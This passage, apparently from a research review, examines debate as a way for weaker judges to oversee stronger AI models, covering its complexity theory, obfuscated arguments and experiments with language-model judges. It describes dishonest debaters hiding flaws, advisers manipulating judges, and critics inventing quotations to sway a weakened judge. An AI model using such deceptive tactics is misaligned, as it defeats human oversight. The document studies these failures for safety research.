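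Researchers disagree about how general this effect is. *Offloading Score* (2026) treats it as well established that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, whereas Rosbach and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite an experiment in which time pressure made people rely on tools less. Two older experiments, summarised in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), suggest one reason. In one, people saw an AI system's prediction first, and extra time made them more likely to move away from it when it was wrong. In the other, people made their own decision first, and extra time made them more likely to accept the system's advice. In both, people with less time were more likely to stick with whatever came first. If that holds for debates, a judge with little time might do better to form a view of the text before reading any arguments.

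People don't always use extra time to check advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people deliberated for longer when the stakes were higher, yet tended to defer more to wrong advice. The researchers varied the stakes, not the time available, so the longer deliberation may not have caused the errors.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates the effect of checking time by using a language model as the reviewer. The prompt set a penalty in minutes for each check and a much larger penalty for each missed error. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30 per cent, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the prompt put the rate at 3 per cent, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. Across the whole experiment, the model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed one, and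 all 16 missed errors came from reviews in which it looked up no such line.

The reviewer had both the facts and the ability to use them, so the gap was almost entirely one of time. How one model follows prices in a prompt is a poor guide to how tired people behave. But the method is useful because a record of what a judge opened can show whether the judge didn't look or looked and didn't understand.

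### Why debate helped with hidden stories but not with timed ones

These results appear to conflict with those of Michael and colleagues, who found that debate helped when the stories were hidden. Part of the conflict arises because the two teams compared debate with different baselines. Michael and colleagues used consultancy and never tested quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues used the story plus quotations chosen by both sides, which is a much harder baseline to beat, and never tested consultancy.

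Both results could therefore be true. Khan and colleagues' model judges also did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, debate beat consultancy mostly by showing the judge evidence for both answers. If that is true more generally, debate had less to add in Parrish and colleagues' study, where the baseline already included that evidence. This is probably the main explanation, although Michael and colleagues do not give it.

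They offer three other explanations, and warn that the raw accuracies can't be compared because the judges' access and the choice of questions differed. The first explanation is that judges who can skim a story may learn more from skimming than from the debaters, and so pay the debaters little attention. Skimming did help, since judges with 90 seconds and no other help were right 62 to 70 per cent of the time, while a judge with no access would be guessing. Further help still raised accuracy, with quotations adding several points and Bowman and colleagues' assistant adding 28.

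The timed debates were also shorter. Parrish and colleagues' writers produced one or two rounds, while Michael and colleagues' debates could always continue for another round. The difference in length was small, since the longer debates averaged 2.7 rounds. Expecting a reply may matter more, because it gives a debater a reason not to lie. However, Arnesen and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in one-round debates. Their models trained for that format also gave judges more useful arguments than pairs of advisers trained separately. Neither kind of model could reply to an opponent, so the benefit apparently came from competition during training.

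Unlike Parrish and colleagues' judges, Michael and colleagues' could also ask questions. In pilots without questions, Michael and colleagues found that judges were sometimes left with basic confusions, and that debates often ended too early because the honest debater thought the case was already won. They did not measure the effect of allowing questions, but Bowman and colleagues' participants got most of their help by asking for a particular passage, so questions could well matter to a judge who is short of time.

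To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary access and help independently. They could use recorded debates about QuALITY stories to test new judges, who would get no time, 90 seconds or five minutes to read the story. Within each group, some judges would get no help, some only the quotations from the debate, and some the full debate. If skimming is the explanation, the full debate should help more than the quotations when judges can't see the story, and this advantage should shrink as they get more time to read it. If the baseline is the explanation, the full debate should add little to the quotations even for judges who can't see the story.

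Testing the other two explanations would require new debates. The researchers could let only half the judges ask questions. To separate the effect of length from that of the threat of a reply, they could tell some debaters that there will be one round and others that there may be more, then stop every debate after the first round.

The experiment would need about 1,100 independent judgements in each condition to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. That is roughly seven times as many as Michael and colleagues had for debates between people.

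## Judges limited in computation: the theory of debate and restricted models

The mathematical theory of debate also assumes a judge who is short of time, though the shortage can be far greater than in the experiments with stories. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) replace the human judge with a program that must run in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

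The questions this judge can answer alone form a class called P. If a single adviser may propose a solution, the judge can also settle questions in NP, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check, as with a large sudoku. With two debaters and enough turns, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. The debate result assumes that both debaters play perfectly.

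### Ten rounds to check 1,024 steps

Suppose 1,024 transactions pass through a bank account. Alice, one of the debaters, claims the closing balance is £8,310, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has the full list of transactions but time to check only one.

Irving and colleagues' procedure for long calculations starts by asking Alice for the balance at the halfway point, after 512 transactions. She says £5,120. If Bob thought this figure was wrong, the dispute would move to the first half of the list. He accepts it, so the error he alleges must lie in the second half. Alice then gives the balance after 768 transactions, Bob chooses again, and the disputed stretch keeps halving:

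1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten rounds, they disagree only about transaction 700. Both accept that the balance before it was £6,204. The list shows a payment of £35, and Alice says that this left £6,196. The judge does the subtraction, gets £6,169 and decides for Bob.

If Alice's closing balance is wrong, at least one half of the list contains an error, so Bob can always choose a half that has one. If all her figures are right, none of Bob's choices can lead to a wrong step. The honest side therefore wins, provided it knows the true balances. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one round, so twenty rounds are enough for a million transactions and a hundred would cover about 10³⁰.

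The judge in this example has a time gap, since an afternoon would be enough to check the whole list. With 10³⁰ transactions, no realistic amount of time would be enough, but the judge would still get every individual step right. The theory doesn't cover a judge who can't follow the step where the debate ends.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this problem with a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow their dispute to whether one statement follows from three others, all about "left adjoints" and "forgetful functors". A judge might be able to check the logic without knowing what the words mean, but Irving and colleagues aren't sure that people can do this reliably. They add that experts often reason with concepts that nobody has formalised, so the judge has no mechanical step to check.

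Irving and colleagues raise a similar doubt about memory. In theory, a judge who could follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred would be just as powerful as one who could follow them all. An amateur can judge a game of Go between masters by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. But the researchers suspect that people restricted in this way would make more mistakes.

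Their theory concerned a judge with limited computation, but their own experiment limited the judge's information, as the later experiments with hidden stories did. Few AI systems in 2018 were better than people at anything useful for such a test, so they gave the debaters more knowledge than the judge instead of better reasoning. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a small neural network acting as the judge. The network recognised 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, each arguing for a different digit, it picked the right one 88.9 per cent of the time. Part of this gain came from making the dishonest debater name a digit in advance, since accuracy was 74.4 per cent without that rule.

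### How much work the debaters and the judge must do

In the original theory, an honest debater may need to carry out the whole calculation to know which half is wrong, and no real AI system could do that for 10³⁰ steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed procedures in which the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Alice writes out all her working, Bob points to one alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that, so the number of human judgements stays the same however long the working is.

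These procedures treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that gives a verdict on any question put to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters consider only that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close to three-quarters.

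The number of judgements can be fixed and still be large. If a shift in raters' opinions never moves the conclusion by more than the size of the shift, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed point with the constants in the published procedure. Far fewer would probably be enough, because theorists rarely try to make such constants small.

The main restriction in doubly-efficient debate is that a person must be able to check all the working in Alice's argument, given enough time, so the method deals with a gap in time alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle gives wrong answers to some questions. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Voudouris and colleagues in which systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, a risk that a more varied panel of judges might reduce.

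Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's effort by how many bits of the debate and the question it must read. They call the minimum the debate query complexity. They represent the calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, the judge reads ten bits to learn which gate Bob means, one bit for Alice's claimed output and two for the gate's inputs, which makes thirteen. In general, the number is at most

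log₂(number of gates) + 3

so a circuit with a billion gates needs about 33 bits. This is a striking result about reading time, but the debaters again have unlimited computing power. The paper lists debaters with realistic limits as an open problem.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Limits on the debaters matter because a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it arose in practical tests of debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example about prime numbers.

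Let x be the product of two very large primes. A standard test quickly shows that x is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice claims that x is prime anyway. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, says that none of them contains a factor, and asks Bob which range she is wrong about. She divides the range he picks into ten again, and they repeat this until one number is left. To choose correctly each time, Bob would have to find a factor of x, and no known method is fast enough for large enough numbers. He will almost certainly end up at a number that does not divide x. The judge will then decide for Alice, although both debaters know that her argument contains an error that neither can locate.

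The example is artificial, because a judge who knew about the test could run it and ignore the debate. On other questions, a debater may have good reason to think an argument is wrong but no short proof. Giving the judge more time for the final step wouldn't help, because the judge gets that step right but the honest debater lacks the computation to find the error.

In prover–estimator debate, the procedure in the 2025 paper, Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right, and in proportion to his error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the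 next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw she can't find herself.

With this procedure, Bob may need more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. Since 2³ᑫ is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten, Alice can make only a few per round.

The other cost is that some correct arguments lose. An honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make only a small difference to the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number that measures how sensitive the argument is. The procedure rejects sensitive arguments because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones. (The first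 version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.)

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show what stability means with a claim that is true if most papers in a field support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do, but the true share is no more than half. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, and these are among the two-thirds she counts as support. If Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, his chance of exposing a false one is at least

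(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, being wrong about a single one could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob wins if he shows that Alice's argument is this sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

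If an argument has five levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing a false claim. About 3,070 debates, with one human judgement each, would raise that to 95 per cent. Checking every paper at every level would take 99⁵ judgements, or about 9.5 billion. The repeated-debate procedure has a guarantee for each individual question, whereas prover–estimator debate's guarantee for the honest estimator holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure of this kind can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

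Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of which tells the truth. They show that a judge can use spot checks to verify the work of one untrusted system if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements it depends on. In one version, a conclusion that could survive errors in 1 per cent of the judgements needs of the order of a hundred checks, however long the computation is. The judge is no more realistic, because the spot checks still depend on correct answers from the oracle.

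### A model in place of the non-expert

These theorems describe an ideal judge who answers a few small questions perfectly. They can't show how well a person or a language model judges when it lacks the capacity for a task, so researchers need experiments, which are slow. A sandwiching study with people usually takes several weeks to set up, and participants may need tens of minutes for each question.

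Samuel Bowman, who led the first sandwiching experiment, suggested a faster version called artificial sandwiching. A language model replaces the non-expert, and some restriction stops it from solving the task alone. The model could simply be small. In another of Bowman's examples, the model has a short context window, so it can take in only a little text at once. It has to answer questions about a long document by cross-examining a second model that can read all of it at once. Both models have access to the document, and the instructions warn the short-context model not to trust its helper too readily.

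A short context window can imitate different weaknesses, depending on how the model can use the document. If the model is given only the opening pages, it has a knowledge gap like that of the judges who couldn't see the story. If it can open any page but loses access to earlier ones, it is more like a hurried reader, and letting it keep notes and reread pages would offset much of this limitation. A short window is a poor way to simulate a lack of skill, because it doesn't directly make the model worse at reasoning about the text it has.

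Bowman worried mainly that two models might differ only in capability. If the stronger model always tries to give the right answer, the weaker one should ask it to do the task and accept the result, which would score well without any oversight. The experimenter may have to introduce misalignment deliberately. Debate does this by making one side defend the wrong answer, but this limits researchers to testing procedures in which the two sides are opponents.

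One response to this proposal suggested using chess, with a strong program that occasionally recommends a bad move to a weaker player. Bowman wasn't sure this would capture what makes alignment hard, rather than the general problem of learning from noisy advice.

### Debaters with a calculator

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found a similar problem in how researchers score these experiments. A judge that believes whatever a truthful model says will score as highly accurate, even though it offers no protection against a dishonest one. In their trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer over 90 per cent of the time. They therefore propose measuring how much a procedure rewards honesty, by comparing the probability the judge assigns to the right answer when a model argues for it with the probability it assigns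 to the wrong answer when the model argues for that.

They tried this measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and more capable models as debaters and advisers. Some of these models also had a calculator, which the judge did not. Converted to percentage points, the difference in the judge's belief between right and wrong answers was as follows:

| Procedure | Advantage of the right answer |
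|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions | 61 points |
| Consultancy | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 68 to 71 points |

Debate rewarded honesty most, but only six to nine points more than letting the judge decide alone. Consultancy did very badly. A judge that could question its adviser believed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation gave the adviser more chances to manipulate the judge. This was a small demonstration with a single judge, so the ranking may not hold for other judges.

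The calculator probably had little to do with these results. The researchers generated the wrong answers with a prompt that asked for conceptual mistakes, such as reading "four more than last time" the wrong way round. The prompt discouraged simple arithmetic errors because debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make them. A calculator is little help to a judge deciding between two readings of a sentence. The published summary also combines results with and without the tool, so it doesn't show what difference the calculator made.

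A judge without a calculator would have a time gap if it could do the sums slowly by hand, and a skill gap if it kept getting them wrong. In this experiment, the judge was weaker mainly because it was a less capable model. Kenton and colleagues had created a gap partly by letting the stronger side reason step by step. Other tools would produce different gaps, since web search would give the debaters facts that the judge lacks, and running code would let them do calculations that the judge couldn't finish.

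Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that longer debates were no better than short ones. They point out that the theory predicts a benefit from extra turns only on harder problems. A school mathematics problem has only a few steps, and a judge that can check them all does not need ten rounds of halving.

### Limits on a judge's reasoning tokens

Language models reason by writing text in units called tokens, each a word or part of one. Capping the number of tokens is the closest equivalent to a time limit because the model keeps the same knowledge and underlying ability.

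Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested 16 small models as judges of answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Most of them judged each answer twice, once with 10 tokens and once with up to 8,192. Five of them show how much the effect varied:

| Judge | Correct verdicts, 10 tokens | Correct verdicts, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 43.2% | 65.5% |
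| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The kind of question mattered as much as the model. Of the 13 judges that took both versions, eight did better on mathematics with the short limit and eight did better on general reasoning with the long one. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, the extra tokens raised the Qwen 3 model's accuracy from 71 to 95 per cent.

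These figures are weak evidence about oversight, because every judge also received the correct answer. In mathematics, the judge often only had to check whether two numbers matched, which takes very few tokens. The instructions also differed, since the short version told the judge to look only at the final answer. Laddha and colleagues also report that debate made judges less accurate, but in their version three judges criticised and revised one another's verdicts, and no debaters were assigned to opposing answers.

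The people who had 90 seconds with a story could still guess when time ran out, but a model that spends its whole token allowance on reasoning gives no verdict. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule based on majority approval then treats the missing verdict as a rejection. The researchers calculate the largest effect this could have by counting every unfinished judgement as an approval. To imitate a hurried person, an experimenter could stop the model's reasoning at the limit and ask for its best guess.

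Varying a judge's token limit can separate a lack of time from a lack of skill. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (2025) tested a small reasoning model as an evaluator. The model was very inaccurate with very few tokens and improved as the limit rose to about 1,024. Beyond that, it improved very little and its reasoning became more repetitive. The errors that extra tokens removed were due to a time gap, and those that remained were probably due to a reasoning gap if the model had all the facts.

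The same method could test the theory of debate more directly than a hidden story does. Researchers could give a model the full list of 1,024 transactions but too few tokens to work through it, then compare the verdicts it reaches alone with those it reaches after two debaters have narrowed the dispute to one transaction. If debate makes up only for a lack of computation, its advantage should shrink as the token limit rises. If debate still helped after extra tokens had stopped improving the judge's verdicts alone, that would suggest it also makes up for a lack of skill.

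## Weaker models judging stronger ones on nine tasks

A token limit weakens a judge in only one respect. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used judges that were less capable overall than the debaters. Their 2024 experiment was the first broad test of debate across such a gap. It covered nine tasks with 128 questions each and took about five million calls to language models, whereas earlier tests had mostly used one reading task.

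Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the advisers. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small model that anyone can download), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Gemma was the worst judge and Gemini 1.5 Pro the best, and the other two scored about the same, in between. All four are long out of date, so their scores matter less than how the results changed with the kind of gap and the strength of the judge.

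### What the judge lacks on each task

| Kind of task | Test | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | QuALITY | About a long story |
| Hidden article | BoolQ | Yes or no, about a short Wikipedia article |
| Hidden article | GPQA with explanation | Very hard science, with an expert's explanation for the debaters |
| No hidden article | GPQA | Very hard science, with no explanation for anyone |
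| No hidden article | MMLU | School, university and professional exams |
| No hidden article | TruthfulQA | Chosen to tempt models into common falsehoods |
| No hidden article | PrOntoQA | Which of two chains of logic follows from the stated premises |
| No hidden article | GSM8K | Which of two short programs solves a school mathematics problem |
| Images | MMMU | University-level, with pictures |

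On the first three tasks, the debaters can quote an article that the judge can't see, as in the hidden-story experiments. On the next five, the judge sees the same material as the debaters, and the intended gap is in skill. For example, one GSM8K problem is to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The judge must work out which of two programs produces the correct answer, five. On the image task, the judge and the debaters also see the same pictures.

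Among the tasks that hide text from the judge, only QuALITY gives a fairly clean knowledge gap. Kenton and colleagues note that models probably know many of the facts in BoolQ already, so hiding the article may withhold very little. The GPQA explanations set out why the correct answer is correct, so showing one to the judge would close a reasoning gap along with the knowledge gap.

Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote four drafts of each speech and picked the most persuasive. The judge then answered without writing out any reasoning. In consultancy, the adviser argued for the correct answer in one run and the wrong one in another.

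### Results by kind of gap

When the article was hidden, three of the four judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy or when answering alone. Khan and colleagues' result therefore held on two further tasks and with different models, except for Gemma, which did no better with a debate than without one.

Every judge did best when it received the article. Even Gemma gained more from reading it than from a debate about it between two much stronger models. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, say that in theory debate should do almost as well as giving the judge the full information, or even better, but that in these experiments it did significantly worse. Although an overseer who could have the article wouldn't need a debate, the comparison shows that the judges could use the missing facts and that much of their value was lost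 in the debate.

Without a hidden article, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

On the image task, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference between debate and answering alone was not significant either (p = 0.11).

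The one favourable result is weak. Kenton and colleagues treat two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, as informative. A standard correction for two comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, and the result's p-value of 0.037 would no longer be significant.

The null results are not strong evidence that debate is useless, though, because a gain of two or three percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Suppose that hearing a debate changes whether the judge is right, in either direction, on 30 per cent of questions. To have an 80 per cent chance of reaching significance, debate would have to raise accuracy by roughly six points on the 640 questions in this group, and by nearly 14 points on the 128 image questions.

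Debate beat consultancy on the tasks without a hidden article. Kenton and colleagues find this encouraging but admit that consultancy is probably easy to beat, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said these tests had produced no positive results for debate, which he called a little disappointing.

The kind of gap also affected what a better debater was worth. The researchers rated five debaters on an Elo scale, as in chess, from debates judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. A debater rated Eᵢ should beat one rated Eⱼ with probability

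1 / (1 + 10^((Eⱼ − Eᵢ)/500))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 61 per cent of the time. With a hidden article, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Without one, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the judge's accuracy varied less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge depends more on the debaters when they have information it can't get for itself.

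All the debaters did better when arguing for the right answer. On tasks without a hidden article, this advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill, whereas Khan and colleagues had found that it did with stories. The evidence that debate will improve as models do is therefore much weaker where the judge lacks skill than where it lacks facts.

### The usable band

Kenton and colleagues discount two of their judges when they interpret the tasks without a hidden article. They think Gemma was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the same model as the debaters, so it was no weaker than they were. Only the two judges between them in strength both needed the debate's help and were able to use it.

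Khan and colleagues had already seen debate fail above this band, when GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself. But the upper limit depends on the kind of gap. Although Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, it benefited from debates about articles it could not see, because it lacked the facts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later found the same upper limit on programming problems. Replacing the judge with a model of the debaters' size cut debate's lead over consultancy from 0.140 to 0.033, on a measure where a perfect judge scores 1. The lead shrank mainly because the better judge needed less help to assess an answer.

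The lower limit is harder to establish. The evidence that Gemma was too weak to use a debate is largely that it didn't benefit from one, and if researchers exclude every judge that doesn't benefit, they can't discover that debate fails for weak judges. They need a separate test, fixed in advance, such as showing the judge a single faulty step with a correct explanation of the fault and seeing whether it agrees. The two judges inside the band were also about equally capable, so the experiment can't show how results change with judge strength within it.

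The strongest judge's mistakes suggest that the lower limit can be quite high. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't use this. By contrast, when people misjudged debates about hidden stories, the honest side had usually neglected good evidence.

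The TruthfulQA errors were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited a convenient reading. Two happened because the honest debater argued poorly, and two more because the judge let the dishonest debater focus it on only part of the question. One was another logical error, and the last involved a question that could not be settled without outside information.

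So the upper limit of the band depends on the judge's ability relative to the debaters, and the lower limit on its ability relative to the difficulty of the task. There may be no space between these limits. On some tasks, any judge able to follow the argument might also be able to answer alone, so debate wouldn't help. Proponents of debate are relying on such tasks being rare. Choosing a judge inside the band is a reasonable way to study how debate works, but it can't show whether people will fall inside the band when they oversee a superhuman system.

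The limits might change if models learned to judge better. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training favours direct answers, since models mostly answer questions, both for users and in tests, and rarely judge debates. The baseline would then have an unfair advantage, which some training in judging might remove. Shah and colleagues also blame the judges and say the debaters' arguments seem quite good, but Michael thinks models are poor at both debating and judging.

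### Room to reason

The debaters could plan in private before each speech, but the judge had to answer at once. This widened the gap between them, and part of that gap was the judge's smaller amount of computation. Kenton and colleagues therefore compared this with a judge that reasoned in writing before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning). This should have helped if the judge mainly lacked computation, but it made no consistent difference and sometimes reduced accuracy.

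They suggest that a weak judge that works through the problem itself gives less weight to the debaters' reasoning, which may be better than its own. They did not test this explanation. A person who struggled to a wrong answer and grew attached to it might do the same. These models had little of the training in extended reasoning that later ones received, so we can't tell from this result whether more computation would help a current model to judge.

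Other changes had little effect. Judges did no better with three rounds than with one, or after seeing six worked examples, and it didn't matter whether the debaters spoke at the same time or in turn. The researchers call the lack of benefit from extra rounds a mildly negative sign, because rebuttal is supposed to be one of debate's main strengths. They add that models might use later rounds better if developers trained them to debate. They regard the experiment's main limitation as the fact that it only prompted models to debate and did not train them. The DeepMind team has continued this work but, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026) in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, had not yet published its more recent debate experiments.

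### When the adviser chooses its side

An AI system in real use would usually argue for the answer it believes is right rather than one assigned to it, and would sometimes be mistaken. Kenton and colleagues studied this case with open consultancy, in which the adviser defends the answer it would have given alone. They reused existing conversations, selecting those in which the adviser's assigned answer matched its own. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have given and the other has to oppose it.

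Gemini 1.5 Pro's own answer was right on 88 per cent of questions with a hidden article, 84 per cent of those without one and 71 per cent of those with images. In open consultancy, judges simply followed the stronger model and were about equally convinced when its answer was right and when it was wrong. In open debate they followed it less often, so they did a little worse when it was right and much better when it was wrong.

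Whether this is a good trade depends on what the judgement is for. Take the tasks without a hidden article. If a is the judge's accuracy when the stronger model is right and b its accuracy when that model is wrong, then

overall accuracy = 0.84a + 0.16b

A judge who always agrees with the stronger model has a = 100 per cent and b = 0, and scores 84 per cent. Suppose a debate changes a to 85 per cent and b to 60 per cent. The judge now catches most of the model's mistakes, but its overall accuracy falls to 81 per cent. Making up for each point lost when the model is right takes more than five points gained when it is wrong. The better the model, the more overall accuracy favours a judge who agrees with everything.

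In the experiment, when the article was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in either format, and the weaker judges did better in open consultancy. After a reader pointed out that weak judges would have scored higher in the original results by trusting the adviser, the researchers found that their code had selected conversations using the judge's own answer instead of the adviser's. Correcting this raised the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly the adviser's own, which is what a judge would score by deferring to it.

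If developers used these verdicts for training, a judge that approves everything would reward the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Kenton and colleagues therefore think it matters most that the weak judge notices when the stronger model is wrong, and debate was clearly better on that measure.

Judges also did worse against an adviser defending its own mistaken answer than against one assigned a wrong answer. The researchers' explanation is that a capable model makes its mistakes on the harder questions, while the experimenter assigns wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike. If so, experiments with assigned answers probably overstate how well a weak judge would catch a stronger model's real mistakes. Even the experiments in which the adviser chose its own answer may understate the difficulty. The adviser was still told to argue for its answer, and the researchers think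 its honesty training may have made it worse at arguing for wrong answers.

### A gap in everything at once

Kenton and colleagues chose weaker models as judges because they expect superhuman AI to exceed people in many ways at once, including mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and they argue that the gap in an experiment should also come from several capabilities. They also doubt that real overseers will have anything like the software that certifies quotations, which the hidden-story experiments relied on heavily. Carro and colleagues accept the argument for a gap in several capabilities. They choose debaters that score higher than their judges on general benchmarks, so that the gap can include persuasive skill, though they call these benchmarks a limited measure.

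The argument is a good reason not to rely on hidden stories alone, but when a judge is weaker in several ways at once, it is hard to tell why debate failed. Gemma knew fewer facts than the debaters and was worse at logic. It may also have struggled with long texts. When the researchers added six worked examples to its instructions, it failed to give a usable answer in debates on three of the tasks, and they suspect that the text had become too long for it. Judges also often favoured an answer because of its position, first or second, and did so more in debates than elsewhere. Any of these weaknesses, or a tendency to believe whichever side sounds more confident, could explain why debate didn't help Gemma, and each would need a different remedy.

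A broad gap between two models may also differ from the gap between a person and a superhuman system. A small model may lose track of a three-round debate that an adult could follow, but it may also have memorised facts that a person doesn't know. Gemma's failure could come from a weakness that human overseers wouldn't share.

The nine tasks can partly show whether a judge fails because it lacks knowledge or because it reasons poorly. PrOntoQA states every premise, so missing facts can't explain a judge's failure there, while an MMLU question may require a fact, an inference or both. But the significance tests pool all five tasks without a hidden article. If debate helped on questions of fact and hurt on questions of logic, the two effects could cancel out, and the pooled result would look like no effect.

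The experiment also included a version of each remedy from the lease example. Giving the judge the article helped even the weakest model, so where the article was hidden, missing facts were a large part of the problem. Giving the judge room to reason didn't help consistently, but more capable judges did better on every kind of task. This suggests that on the tasks without a hidden article, the weaker judges lacked ability more than time. The more capable judges both knew more and reasoned better, so the results don't show which of the two gave them their advantage.

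To find out, researchers would have to weaken one model in one way at a time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes close with an experiment that trains a model on mathematics problems using an AI judge's verdicts. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its chain-of-thought reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, which left its knowledge intact. When a critic attacked a solution and nobody answered, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts, though it had made no difference in preliminary tests with the ordinary judge. The researchers treat this as tentative evidence, but it suggests that extra rounds, which made no difference in the nine-task experiment, can help a judge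 that mainly lacks room to reason.

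## Recent models judging code and logic

In Kenton and colleagues' nine-task experiment, debate gave weaker judges little reliable help when the judges could see everything the debaters could. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found clear gains in the same situation with newer models, though only for some judges.

In their version, a model called the proposer writes a solution, and a second copy of the same model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. The researchers mainly compared this with a form of open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. They also ran both procedures without the later speeches, so that the judge saw only the solution, or the solution and the critic's first statement.

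The programming tasks were competition problems, where a solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The logic tasks came from ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of grids and must then apply it to a new grid to produce the exact output. Both kinds of problem contain all the information needed to solve them, so the judge's weakness is mostly a reasoning gap.

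### Scoring the judge

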